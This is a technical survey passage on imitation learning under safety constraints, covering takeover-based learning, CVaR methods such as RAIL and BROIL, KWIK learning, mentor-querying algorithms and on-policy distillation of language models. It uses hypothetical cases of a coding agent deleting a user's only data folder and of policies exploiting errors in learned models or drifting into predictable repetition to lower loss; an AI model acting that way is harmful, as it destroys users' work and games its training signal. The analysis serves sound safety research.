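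*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes a similar cycle in which a robot collects a batch of experience, the system updates the policy offline, and engineers test the result on the robot before the next round. These tests can show whether an apparent improvement is real. The survey also warns that a policy can exploit errors in a learned model of the world, so that the model predicts better results than the robot achieves. Errors in inferred costs can mislead training in the same way.

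### Late, missing and overcautious interventions

Methods that learn from takeovers can blame the wrong action when the person intervenes late. In the five-decision run from lane to ditch, the decisive mistake was not steering back from the gravel at decision 3. If the person takes over after decision 4, RLIF penalizes a turn of the wheel in the ditch, which made no difference. Reinforcement learning can trace the penalty back to decision 3, but only if the data include other runs in which steering back avoided the takeover.

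Expert intervention learning handles delays with a fixed window. In the small-car experiments, the last 15 steps before a takeover, about three metres, counted as bad. If the mistake happened 20 steps before the takeover, it would count as good enough, and training would encourage it. A longer window would include the mistake but would also count more harmless actions as bad. Spencer and colleagues found that a poorly chosen window gradually reduces the method's performance to about that of HG-DAgger.

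When the person fails to intervene, the effect depends on the method. HG-DAgger records nothing, so the learner misses a correction but doesn't receive a wrong label. Expert intervention learning treats the lack of intervention as approval, and RLIF gives the bad action the same reward as a good one. Luo and colleagues' simulated person misses 5 per cent of the errors that exceed δ. With policy D, this would mean a fall that the person doesn't prevent about once in 20,000 decisions. Some methods try to guarantee that the learner asks for help before such an error, but learning from takeovers doesn't provide that guarantee.

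Overcautious people cause the opposite problem. If a passenger grabs the wheel at every sharp bend, though the car would have got round safely, RLIF teaches the car to avoid sharp bends. RLIF minimises takeovers rather than harm, and a parked car causes no takeovers unless someone treats standing still as a mistake. Frequent takeovers also keep the learner from reaching states it needs to learn about. At the extreme, the person drives all the time and the method becomes behaviour cloning.

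Spencer and colleagues measured this trade-off in simulation by changing how bad an action had to be before the expert intervened. After 200 decisions, the learner did best with an expert who was neither very strict nor very lenient. A strict expert used up many samples of its own driving, and a lenient one gave too little feedback. The learner also needed the expert to intervene consistently. In a car-racing game, the expert often gave very different scores to situations that looked alike, so it intervened in some and not in others. Expert intervention learning and HG-DAgger both learned faster than DAgger at first, but then stopped improving.

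Takeovers can therefore become rarer either because the learner has improved or because the supervisor has become less attentive. *Physical AI* recommends reporting the rate of human intervention and the number of safety incidents separately. If takeovers fall while incidents rise, the supervisor is probably missing errors, and a method that learns from takeovers is treating those errors as acceptable.

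## Rare catastrophes and the limits of expected cost

A method that weights every error by its cost can still produce a policy that rarely fails catastrophically, because the total cost J(π) is an average over runs. Suppose a drive along the country road takes 1,000 decisions. A steady policy drifts a little on every drive and always costs 10. A risky policy costs nothing on 99 drives out of 100, but on the remaining drive it goes into the ditch at the start and costs 1,000. Both have an expected cost of 10, so minimising expected cost, as AggreVaTe does through the expert's cost-to-go, gives no general reason to prefer the steady policy.

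A designer could break the tie by giving the ditch a higher cost. If each decision made there cost 10 instead of 1, the risky policy's expected cost would rise to 100. This is arguably enough, since minimising the average would be right if the cost function fully reflected the harm, but it requires the designer to quantify the catastrophe's harm before training. Alternatively, the designer could keep the costs unchanged and give the worst runs more weight.

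### Conditional value at risk

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost of a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. At 5 per cent, it is the average cost of the worst five drives in a hundred. The steady policy's CVaR is 10, since every drive costs 10. The risky policy's worst five drives are one that costs 1,000 and four that cost nothing, so its CVaR is 1,000/5 = 200.

For training, CVaR has a more convenient form. If Z is the total cost of a run, then

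CVaR(Z) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(0, Z − ν)]/0.05 }.

The best ν is a cost level that separates the worst 5 per cent of runs from the rest. For the risky policy it is 0, which gives 0 + 10/0.05 = 200. For the steady policy it is 10, and the result is also 10 because no run costs more.

*Value at risk*, an older measure, is only the cost level itself. At 5 per cent it is 10 for the steady policy and 0 for the risky one, so the risky policy scores better even though it is the one that ends up in the ditch. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, reject value at risk partly because it does not account for costs beyond the chosen percentile. It is also much harder to optimise.

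CVaR can still give rare catastrophes too little weight, because at 5 per cent it is at most 20 times the mean when costs are never negative. A one-in-a-million chance of a cost of 1,000 has a mean of 0.001 and a CVaR of 0.02, which would hardly affect training. Averaging over a smaller share of the worst runs would give the catastrophe more weight, but the average cost of the worst 0.01 per cent of runs is much harder to measure than that of the worst 5 per cent.

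### RAIL and the tail of the learner's runs

*RAIL* (Santara, Naik and colleagues, 2017), short for "risk-averse imitation learning", added CVaR to GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning). GAIL trains two networks against each other, a discriminator and the learner's policy. The discriminator learns to distinguish the learner's states and actions from the expert's. The policy acts in the environment and changes until the discriminator can no longer distinguish them. The discriminator's output serves as a learned cost, so neither the designer nor the expert has to supply one.

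When Santara and colleagues plotted the true costs of 250 runs in two tasks, GAIL's learners had more very bad runs than the expert. RAIL therefore minimises

GAIL's loss + λ · CVaR of the learned cost of a run,

where CVaR covers the worst tenth of runs and λ sets its weight, between 0.25 and 0.75 depending on the task. In each round, the system samples runs of the current policy, estimates their CVaR and updates both networks and ν.

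RAIL was tested on five simulated control tasks, using between 18 and 240 recorded expert runs per task. The table shows the average reward in the worst tenth of 50 test runs. These rewards are the true ones built into the tasks, and higher is better.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −6.3 | −13.3 | −9.4 |
| Hopper | 2,675 | 1,348 | 3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,357 | 2,221 | 2,946 |
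| Walker | 2,311 | 3,359 | 3,940 |
| Humanoid | 4,591 | 1,299 | 4,640 |

RAIL beat GAIL on every task and the expert on three, and its average cost fell about as fast as GAIL's during training. But the worst tenth of 50 runs is only five runs, so one or two falls can decide a comparison. Santara and colleagues also tuned λ for each task while leaving GAIL's settings unchanged.

RAIL needs no task cost. Instead, training reduces the tail of the learned cost, which measures how unlike the expert's a run looks. A drive that ends in a ditch looks unlike the expert's, but so does a harmless drive along the wrong side of an empty car park. The learner also has to make bad runs before training can discourage them. For this reason, Santara and colleagues suggest training in a simulator, though they did not test how well the result would carry over to a real robot.

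### BROIL and uncertainty about the cost function

Brown and colleagues apply CVaR to a different risk, which comes from not knowing the true cost function. A recording of the expert usually fits many cost functions. If the expert never drives on the gravel, the gravel may be slightly worse than the road or disastrous. Their method, BROIL (Bayesian robust optimisation for imitation learning), starts from a probability distribution over these functions, written as rewards instead of costs. The distribution can come from earlier tasks or from *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers how likely each reward function is, given what the expert did.

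For a policy π and a reward function R, let ψ(π,R) be the policy's expected total reward under R. BROIL chooses the policy that maximises

λ · E[ψ(π,R)] + (1 − λ) · CVaR[ψ(π,R)],

where both terms range over the possible reward functions. CVaR is now the mean of the lowest rewards, since low rewards are the bad outcomes. With λ = 1 the policy maximises the average reward and ignores risk, and with λ = 0 only the worst share of reward functions counts. In another version, ψ is the learner's reward minus the expert's. When the dynamics are known and the number of states is finite, BROIL is a linear program, which a computer can solve for thousands of states in a few minutes.

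In one experiment, a factory must decide whether to replace the parts of an ageing machine. Replacement is expensive. Doing nothing is cheaper on average but may be very costly, increasingly so as the machine ages. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior over these costs and used the worst 1 per cent for CVaR. With λ = 1, the policy never replaced anything. With λ = 0, it sometimes replaced parts in the second and third of the machine's four stages of ageing and always did so in the fourth.

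In a second experiment, the learner saw one demonstration on a grid of white and red cells. The demonstrator kept to the white cells, which suggests that red is worse but not by how much. The policy optimised for average reward took a short cut through the red cells, while the version optimised relative to the expert avoided them completely at λ = 0. BROIL achieved better combinations of average reward and CVaR than two earlier methods, one that ignores risk and one that optimises for the worst possible reward function. This is partly because Brown and colleagues scored all the methods on the same 2,000 reward functions that BROIL had optimised for. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the approach to policies trained by gradient descent, without a linear program.

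When the cost function is known, BROIL would not distinguish the steady policy from the risky one, because it applies CVaR only after computing each policy's expected cost, which is 10 for both. It guards against misjudging how bad the ditch is, not against the rare drive that ends there, which is the risk RAIL addresses. Brown and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee safety.

### The sampling problem

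Training can reduce the cost of rare catastrophes only if it includes information about them. If an event happens in 1 per cent of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 95 per cent at n = 299. For an event with a probability of one in 10,000, the same chance requires about 30,000 runs. These figures assume that the runs are independent. If the danger is ice, drives on the same dry afternoon are not independent, because the shared weather makes ice unlikely in all of them.

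Fewer runs can give a misleading result. In a test of 50 drives, the number Santara and colleagues used, the risky policy has a 61 per cent chance of never going into the ditch. If it never does, its measured cost is 0 by any standard, including CVaR, and it looks better than the steady policy.

Observing the event in the real world means letting the policy cause it. In 300 drives, the risky policy goes into the ditch three times on average. Even if a policy completes 300 drives without going into the ditch, this shows only that its rate is probably below 1 per cent. If each occurrence costs 1,000, the expected cost could still be as high as 10 per drive.

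A simulator lets the car crash without hurting anyone, but the simulated crash rate is only as accurate as the simulator's model of ice, tyres and other drivers. A prior estimate can also replace experience. In the machine example, BROIL replaced parts because the prior allowed for expensive breakdowns, although no machine had broken down.

Some tasks can be neither restarted nor simulated accurately. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a program that imitates a sales representative who emails clients, and a relationship with a client is one example. The guarantees for DAgger and AggreVaTe assume that every run starts afresh, even if the last one ended in a crash. A learner that can't start over has to find out which actions are dangerous without trying them, and the most direct way is to ask an expert.

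### KWIK learning

The gates in SafeDAgger and its successors query the expert based on estimates that may be wrong. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) proposed a stricter framework, KWIK learning. A KWIK learner must either give an accurate answer or output "I don't know", and it may output "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

The simplest version keeps a list of all the rules that fit the labels seen so far. If they all give the same output for a new input, the learner returns it. If they differ, the learner outputs "don't know" and receives the correct label, which eliminates at least one rule. With M deterministic rules, one of which is correct, the learner outputs "don't know" at most M − 1 times and never makes a mistake.

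Because a KWIK learner must never be wrong, it may have to ask as many as 999,999 questions when it starts with a million rules. A learner that always follows the majority of the remaining rules would make at most 19 mistakes, because every mistake eliminates at least half of them. The KWIK learner cannot follow the majority, since a single rule that predicts something else might be the correct one.

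KWIK learning doesn't require costs for wrong actions, because the learner makes no mistakes. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) look for guarantees of the form "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes", and cite KWIK as a precedent. A guarantee of being right 95 per cent of the time would not be enough for them, because it allows 50 errors in a drive of 1,000 decisions, and any one of those could be fatal.

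An old story about a neural network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones illustrates the problem. All the Soviet tanks in its training pictures were in sunshine and all the American ones were under cloud, so the network learned to recognise the weather instead. A KWIK learner with one rule for tank types and another for brightness would have requested a label for the first American tank in the sun.

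Taylor and colleagues also describe the obstacles. Efficient KWIK algorithms exist only for simple classes, such as small finite sets of rules or linear rules with few inputs. The correct rule must also be among the candidates. At the hill crests, where the learner can't see whether a bend follows, the expert eventually contradicts both "always slow down" and "never slow down", leaving no candidate rules. A variant called agnostic KWIK tolerates some mismatch, but even for linear rules the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

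### An imitator that defers under disagreement

Cohen and colleagues extend the idea to experts who act at random, so one observed action rarely rules out a policy. Their learner gives each possible expert policy a starting weight, then uses Bayes' rule to update the weights from the expert's actions. At each decision, the learner takes these steps:

1. It ranks the policies by weight and keeps the plausible ones. A policy is plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the policies ranked above it.
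2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any plausible policy assigns to it, and takes the action itself with that probability.
3. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, θ, it hands the decision to the expert, who acts and thereby supplies new data.

Suppose two policies are plausible. One turns left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, and the other turns each way with probability 0.5. The learner then turns left with probability 0.5, turns right with probability 0.3, and asks for help with probability 0.2. If at least one plausible policy would never drive towards the cliff, the learner won't either.

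The safety argument follows from step 2. As long as the expert's true policy stays among the plausible ones, the learner is never more likely to take an action on its own than the expert would be. Including the decisions the expert makes, each action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as under the expert alone. If θ never exceeds 0.01, any sequence of events over 100 decisions is at most 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 times as likely as it would have been with the expert in charge. The argument assumes that the world responds to an action the same way whoever takes it.

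Two theorems support this. The expert's policy stays plausible for ever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. And θ declines over time, because

E[Σₜ θₜ³] ≤ |A|(24/w + 12)/α³,

where |A| is the number of actions. The learner may go on asking for ever, but ever more rarely.

The constants are enormous. With three actions, w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, the expert's policy stays plausible with a probability of at least 99 per cent, but the right-hand side is about 7 × 10¹⁹. The learner could ask at every decision for that many decisions without violating the theorem. The general safety theorem, which shows that an event unlikely enough under the expert stays unlikely under the learner, is similarly weak. Keeping the event's probability below 1 per cent over 100 decisions with these numbers would require the expert's probability of causing it to be around e to the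 power of minus 400 million, so in practice the theorem covers only things that the expert never does.

The results are far better in the one worked example. An agent at a travel company picks restaurants for three demanding clients, some of whom leave for good after a single unsuitable choice. The learner considers about half a million possible agents, with α = 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,000 of which needed a recommendation, it asked the agent 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 trials. The example is favourable because the true agent is one of the half million and her choices depend only on which client is asking.

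Cohen and colleagues acknowledge the same two weaknesses. The policy class must include the expert's policy, and α must be well below w, whose value nobody knows. The learner does not need to know any costs, and the costs can be unbounded, because the theorem concerns the probability of an event rather than its severity.

### Avoiding catastrophe with a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces total cost with the chance of surviving. Each decision's payoff is the probability that it does not cause a catastrophe, and the learner tries to maximise the product of all the payoffs. Small risks accumulate, so a payoff of 0.999 per decision gives a product of only 0.37 over 1,000 decisions. Reaching 0.99 over the same number of decisions requires a payoff of 0.99999 each time.

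The learner can ask a mentor, who shows what to do in the current situation. The *regret* is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret for the whole run and the share of decisions that require the mentor to approach 0 as the run gets longer.

The learner never observes a payoff, because in practice one sees only whether a catastrophe happened. It relies instead on *local generalisation*, which means that using the mentor's action from a similar situation raises the risk by at most L times the distance between the two situations, for some constant L.

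Even so, the goal cannot be achieved in general. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a tiny risk of catastrophe. The learner cannot infer from the mentor's answer in one section which action is safe in another. With a million decisions, 1,000 questions, 32,000 sections and L = 1, the learner has to guess in about 97 per cent of the sections. It therefore makes about 480,000 mistakes, with an average risk of about eight in a million each. Its chance of making all million decisions without a catastrophe is 2 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for the mentor.

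The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary online setting. The algorithm queries the mentor at random times and uses the answers to shift weight towards policies that agree with the mentor, which limits the number of mistakes. It also queries the mentor whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the proposed action, which limits the risk of each mistake.

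The regret is therefore at most the number of mistakes times the largest risk of a single mistake. DAgger's bound uTε is the same kind of product, but u is a fixed property of the task, while the largest risk here shrinks as the mentor's answers cover the inputs more densely.

How fast this works depends on n, the number of features that describe a situation. Apart from constants and logarithms, the regret after T decisions falls as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For a million decisions and one feature, these formulas give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions. With ten features, the regret is about 0.5 and the learner asks about 72 per cent of the time. A camera image has thousands of features, although a good summary of the image might need only a few.

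The guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, so the designer need not know the costs or even L. But some assumption like this is necessary. If every departure from the mentor were fatal, the learner would have to avoid every mistake, and Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible even for classes that are otherwise learnable. Local generalisation is hard to satisfy when a closed bridge differs from an open one by a small sign, unless the features give the sign a lot of weight.

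The regret also compares the learner and mentor only on the situations the learner reaches. If the learner gets into a situation where even the mentor would probably crash, the later risk counts against both. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) addresses this by extending the approach to problems where actions permanently change what happens next. Its algorithm's regret, now measured in total reward, and the number of questions the algorithm asks both grow more slowly than T. This guarantee is weaker, since the total loss may keep growing. It still rules out a fixed chance of an early disaster that forfeits most of the reward, because that loss would grow in proportion to T.

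A learner without a mentor may still be able to abstain. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studies a learner that chooses between following a given policy and abstaining when outcomes can be arbitrarily bad. An algorithm that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. Safe learning is impossible if every situation is far from anything familiar. When inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, a cautious algorithm can reduce its average regret to 0, but the bound worsens exponentially with the number of features. Abstaining must also be safe, which rules out cases such as a car stopping in the fast lane.

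Because KWIK learning, Cohen and colleagues' imitator and the 2024 mentor algorithm use no costs, they also query the expert about choices that don't matter. If the expert habitually passes traffic islands on one side, all three may query that habit just as they would query what to do at the edge of a cliff. Cohen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which learners mainly queried the states with the highest value at risk, and report that these learners needed few labels and kept their losses small. Choosing queries this way requires an estimate of what is at stake, such as BROIL's distribution over reward functions, and a catastrophe missing from the estimate will not trigger a query.

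## Language models trained on their own outputs

An expert's answers are much easier to collect when the expert is a computer program, as it usually is in *distillation*, where a small language model (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher). A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the text used to choose the next. The state s is therefore the prompt plus the text so far, the action a is the next token, and T is the number of tokens in the text.

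If the student learns only from texts that the teacher wrote, distillation is behaviour cloning and suffers from covariate shift. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the texts and the teacher labels them. The student learns from states it reaches itself but, as in DAgger, the loss doesn't depend on the cost of a wrong token.

### The per-token divergence

*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) treats distillation as imitation learning with an interactive expert. The student writes a text in response to a prompt, and the teacher computes its own next-token probabilities at every position in that text. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and the updated student then writes new texts. Unlike DAgger, the method discards the old texts and labels each position with a full set of probabilities instead of a single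 action.

A common training loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π(a|s) is the student's probability for a token and π*(a|s) is the teacher's, the divergence in state s is

D(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) · log(π(a|s)/π*(a|s)).

D is the reverse KL divergence, which is 0 if the two policies give the same probabilities. The forward version swaps π and π*. Training minimises the average of D over the positions in the student's texts. Each update treats those texts as fixed, just as DAgger treats its recorded states.

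The task cost C does not appear in the formula. Suppose the student is a coding agent, a language model that reads files and runs commands, and a user asks it to free some disk space. Whether it begins its reply with "I'll" or "Let me" makes no difference. It then writes a command to delete a folder. The command should name "build", which holds temporary files that the computer can recreate, but the student could wrongly name "data", which holds the only copy of the user's measurements.

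| Student's possible departure | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Divergence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Let me" instead of "I'll" | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1.61 | None |
| "data" instead of "build" | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.26 | Loses the data in one run out of twenty |

The choice of wording contributes six times as much to the loss as the choice of folder. In a 1,000-token text, both are a tiny part of the average loss.

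The teacher's probabilities carry some information about cost. The log ratio is higher when the student writes "data" (6.2) than when it writes "Let me" (3.9), because the teacher almost never deletes that folder. But a teacher can be just as certain about a closing bracket or a stock phrase. The blogger nrehiew similarly writes in *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* that some tokens with a high divergence may differ only in style.

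The performance difference lemma gives a bound for this loss. Let u be the largest difference that the choice of one token can make to the expected cost if the teacher writes everything after it. At each position, the student's expected extra cost is at most u times the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities, which is half the sum of their absolute differences. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to √(D/2). If D̄ is the average divergence on the student's own texts, then

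J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uT√(D̄/2).

With T = 1,000 and D̄ = 0.0002, performance falls by at most 10u. Like DAgger's bound, this one depends on cost only through the maximum, u. This follows from the theory, and the experiments on language models don't measure u.

Agarwal and colleagues measured task scores for students with 77 million to 800 million parameters, using a teacher with about 3 billion. Averaged over the students, the improvement over the starting model from on-policy distillation was 2.1 times that from older distillation methods in summarisation, 1.7 times in translation and 1.9 times in arithmetic. Agarwal and colleagues also recognise that agreement with the teacher may be only a proxy for the real objective, and show how to add a reward for the finished text to the loss.

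### Where the penalty falls

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) cites DAgger as an inspiration. Its method penalises each token the student generates by log π(a|s) − log π*(a|s), which averages to D(s) over the student's choices. The discount factor is zero, so a token's penalty does not depend on what follows.

One example in the report is a riddle about ice cubes in a frying pan. The answer is zero because the ice cubes melt, but the student treated the question as arithmetic. The heaviest penalties fell on the tokens that began misleading phrases. The wrong final answer received no penalty because it followed predictably from the text before it. Similarly, when the car went from its lane into the ditch, most of the extra cost fell on the last decision that could have kept it on the road.

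The resemblance has limits. If the coding agent first writes that the data folder is the largest and should be deleted, even the teacher may then give "data" a high probability, so the command would receive almost no penalty. The penalty, if any, would fall on the earlier sentence and depend on how unusual that sentence was, not on how valuable the data was.

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a construction in which an early decision receives no credit or blame because its effect appears only in later disagreement. One remedy is to add the later penalties to each token's own penalty. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), this restores the missing credit but makes the updates noisier. A learned value function can reduce the noise but may introduce bias if its predictions are wrong.

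However, later disagreement with the teacher still does not measure harm. By analogy with policy B in the cliff example, a student could lower its total divergence by moving into text that is easy to predict, such as endless repetition. Ignoring later tokens removes this incentive, just as retraining on fixed states does in DAgger. Thinking Machines Lab found no benefit from a discount factor above zero. The 2026 survey reports one study in which giving full credit for later tokens quickly made the student's choices less varied, and partial credit worked better. Neither result tests the analogy directly.

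The measured gains from on-policy distillation are large. Thinking Machines Lab started with an 8-billion-parameter student that had learned from 400,000 prompts with teacher-written answers and scored 60 per cent on AIME'24, a benchmark of competition mathematics. On-policy distillation raised this to 70 per cent with about 77,000 prompts. The lab estimates by extrapolation that cloning would have needed about 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computation, depending on which computation is included. It also cites results from the Qwen3 team, which reached 74.4 per cent with on-policy distillation in 1,800 GPU hours and 67.6 per cent with reinforcement learning in 17,920. These scores count correct answers, so every wrong answer lowers them equally.

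The same kind of penalty appears in work on driving. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (2026) defines the "advantage" of a token in its reinforcement learning baseline as log π*(a|s) − log π(a|s). Despite the name, this measures agreement between the two policies. If two tokens had the same probabilities under both policies, they would have the same advantage even if only one led to a collision.

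### Expert corrections for agents

An agent's decisions are often whole *turns*, each of which may contain reasoning and a command. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) let the student start repairing a software bug, then have a stronger model, the expert, take over at a random turn between 0 and 30 and finish the run. They keep the run only if the repair passes the project's tests, and train the student only on the expert's turns.

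The method was tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The larger student, with 32 billion parameters, solved 31.2 per cent before further training. Training on 3,000 complete expert runs raised this to 36.0 per cent, while training on 961 corrected runs plus 961 expert runs raised it to 39.0 per cent. With 2,000 expert runs and the same 961 corrected runs, it reached 40.0 per cent. Training this model on its own successful runs made it much worse.

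AggreVaTe also has the learner start and the expert finish, but it records the cost of the action tried in between. Lauffer and colleagues use the outcome only to accept or reject the run. If the student deletes a file that the tests need and nobody can restore, even the expert fails, and the system discards the run. If the student causes damage that the expert repairs, the student learns the repair, but the training loss ignores the turn that caused the damage. The method therefore teaches recovery from errors but doesn't directly teach the student to avoid irreversible ones.

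Passing the tests also doesn't show that every step was worth copying. Some successful runs contained long loops in which the model reread the same files. When the researchers left these runs in the data, the 32-billion-parameter student's score fell from 40.0 to 36.4 per cent. Lauffer and colleagues add that DAgger's no-regret guarantee is not known to apply to their method.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stay closer to the original algorithm and apply DAgger's random mixture of expert and learner to whole turns. On SWE-bench Verified, students trained this way with 4 and 8 billion parameters solved 27.3 and 29.8 per cent of the problems, compared with 23.4 and 26.2 per cent for on-policy distillation. On 100 held-out problems from the training collection, the smaller student solved only one more problem than with on-policy distillation,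 and the larger only three more.

They also tested what they call an AggreVaTe-style version, in which the student acts up to a chosen turn and the teacher acts from then on. This version switches from student to teacher as AggreVaTe does, but it doesn't use the cost-to-go. Every label still has a weight of 1, so the results are not evidence about training on costs.

### Weights from uncertainty and disagreement

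Many 2026 papers weight tokens unequally, usually to make learning faster or more stable. In *TIP*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) score each token by the student's uncertainty h, measured as the entropy of its probabilities, and by the student's divergence δ from the teacher. They scale both to between 0 and 1 and combine them as h + δ − hδ, which is high if either is high. This score catches tokens where the student is confident but wrong, which entropy alone would miss.

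In one test of entropy alone, training on half the tokens raised a 4-billion-parameter student's score on a mathematics benchmark from 76.7 to 78.6 per cent and cut peak memory from 72 to 38 gigabytes. Training on only a fifth lowered the score to 74.1 per cent. The method can save memory without harming accuracy, but its weights don't reflect the consequences of each choice. In the disk-space example, the choice between "I'll" and "Let me" has both higher entropy and higher divergence than the choice of folder, so the method would give it more weight.

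*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) instead uses the teacher's uncertainty to decide where to apply the forward divergence. In *Token Utility for On-Policy Distillation via Local Trust-Region Optimization*, Sadagopan, Chen and Lingam (2026) calculate how much a small change in the student's probabilities can reduce the distillation loss at each position. They call this the token's utility, although it measures the effect on the training loss rather than on the task. When they kept half the tokens, student entropy, divergence and TIP's score each selected nearly the same positions as their measure.

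For agents, *SOD* (2026) weights each step by how reliable the teacher's guidance is, because that guidance can mislead once earlier tool calls have gone wrong. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student, uniform weights gave an average score of 34.7, a simple hand-made rule gave 37.1, and the full method scored higher. Lower weights after a failure may help for the same reason that labels from below the cliff are of little use, but they don't increase the weight of the step that caused the failure.

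*StepOPSD* (2026) gives every step the same total weight, on the stated assumption that each is equally critical to the outcome. A 10-token command that follows 490 tokens of reasoning therefore gets half of the two steps' combined weight, instead of 2 per cent. *What and When to Distill* (2026) adds a distillation loss only for the tokens that carry out an action, such as a search or a click. Both methods can put more weight on a command to delete files, but they would treat the command the same whether it deletes "build" or "data".

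A designer can also change the teacher instead of the weights. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a student model to imitate a teacher, which is a copy of itself with safety instructions in its prompt. On 500 harmful responses, the disagreement between the two was concentrated in specific positions and tokens. Disagreement is a better guide to harm here because the safety instructions are the main difference between teacher and student. However, the paper covers refusing harmful requests, not costly actions by agents.

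### Weights from the outcome

Other methods use the outcome of the run. *GEAR* (2026) divides the run's reward among the tokens according to how far the student diverges from a copy of itself that can see the correct answer. The total credit therefore depends on the outcome, but each token's share depends on the disagreement between the student and the copy. *OPPO* (2026) argues that the usual signal ignores the outcome altogether, and assigns credit to tokens using a value estimate that it updates over the course of the text. This estimate reflects the consequences of a token to the extent that it predicts the outcome correctly.

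*MetaOPD* (2026) trains a small network to choose the weights that most reduce the student's validation loss after a trial update. This targets the outcome only if the validation loss reflects it. *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) targets the outcome directly by choosing the weights that most increase the student's reward.

*When to Follow the Teacher* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) has the most explicit cost-based weighting. Its method, AOPD (advantage-based on-policy distillation), multiplies the teacher's probability for each token by the token's advantage. The advantage is the expected final reward if the student writes the token and then continues on its own, minus its expected reward before choosing a token. Because the student finishes the run, AOPD avoids AggreVaTe's problem on the narrow road, where the recorded costs assume an expert driver.

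Suppose a mathematical problem has a short proof and a long one. The student tries each half the time, and completes the short proof in 10 per cent of attempts and the long one in 90 per cent. The teacher always starts the short proof. In the idealised update that Sabbaghi and colleagues analyse, with a step size of 0.1, plain distillation raises the student's probability of starting the short proof from 0.5 to about 0.55, which lowers its success rate from 50 to 46 per cent. AOPD lowers the probability to 0.48, which raises the success rate to 52 per cent. They prove that this AOPD update never lowers the expected reward if the step is small enough. They also show that adding a reward term to plain distillation, as Agarwal and colleagues suggested, doesn't always prevent the fall. Training a neural network only approximates these updates.

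Trying each token and finishing the run separately would take a lot of compute. AOPD instead estimates the weighted loss from the final rewards of ordinary student runs. This requires no extra runs, but the outcome of each run has to serve as the signal for every token in it.

An experiment on 512 student answers illustrates why disagreement between student and teacher is a poor guide to the outcome. Sabbaghi and colleagues replaced the student's token with the teacher's most probable token at the position where the two disagreed most, then let the student finish. A wrong answer became right in 9.6 per cent of cases, and a right answer became wrong in 9.8 per cent. Some of these changes may have come from regenerating the rest of the answer rather than from the new token.

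The scores in the table are percentages. In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student with extra information, such as the correct solution. For the larger teacher, the plain distillation column shows the better of the two KL versions. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task.

| Student and benchmark | Teacher | Plain distillation | GRPO | AOPD |
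|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, competition mathematics | Larger model | 32.6 | 22.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, programming in seven languages | Larger model | 33.3 | 31.1 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, competition mathematics | Itself | 41.7 | 30.6 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, medical questions | Itself | 70.6 | 71.1 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, biology questions | Itself | 44.0 | 38.0 | 32.0 |

AOPD usually did best. It trailed by 12 points on the biology test, but that test had only 50 questions, so the gap was six answers. Sabbaghi and colleagues also used different sampling settings for AOPD and plain distillation, which may explain part of the differences.

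These rewards measure correct answers and passed tests. If they didn't reflect a harm, AOPD wouldn't account for it either. Suppose the coding agent receives the same reward whichever folder it deletes. Both arguments then have an advantage of zero, and so does AOPD's average update at that token. Plain distillation would still move the student towards "build", because the teacher almost always writes it. The formulas therefore imply that weighting by an incomplete reward can remove a protection that simple imitation provides.

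Rare catastrophes are as hard to sample when training language models on their own outputs as they are in driving, and weighting mistakes by their outcomes has no effect on a mistake that never happens during training.

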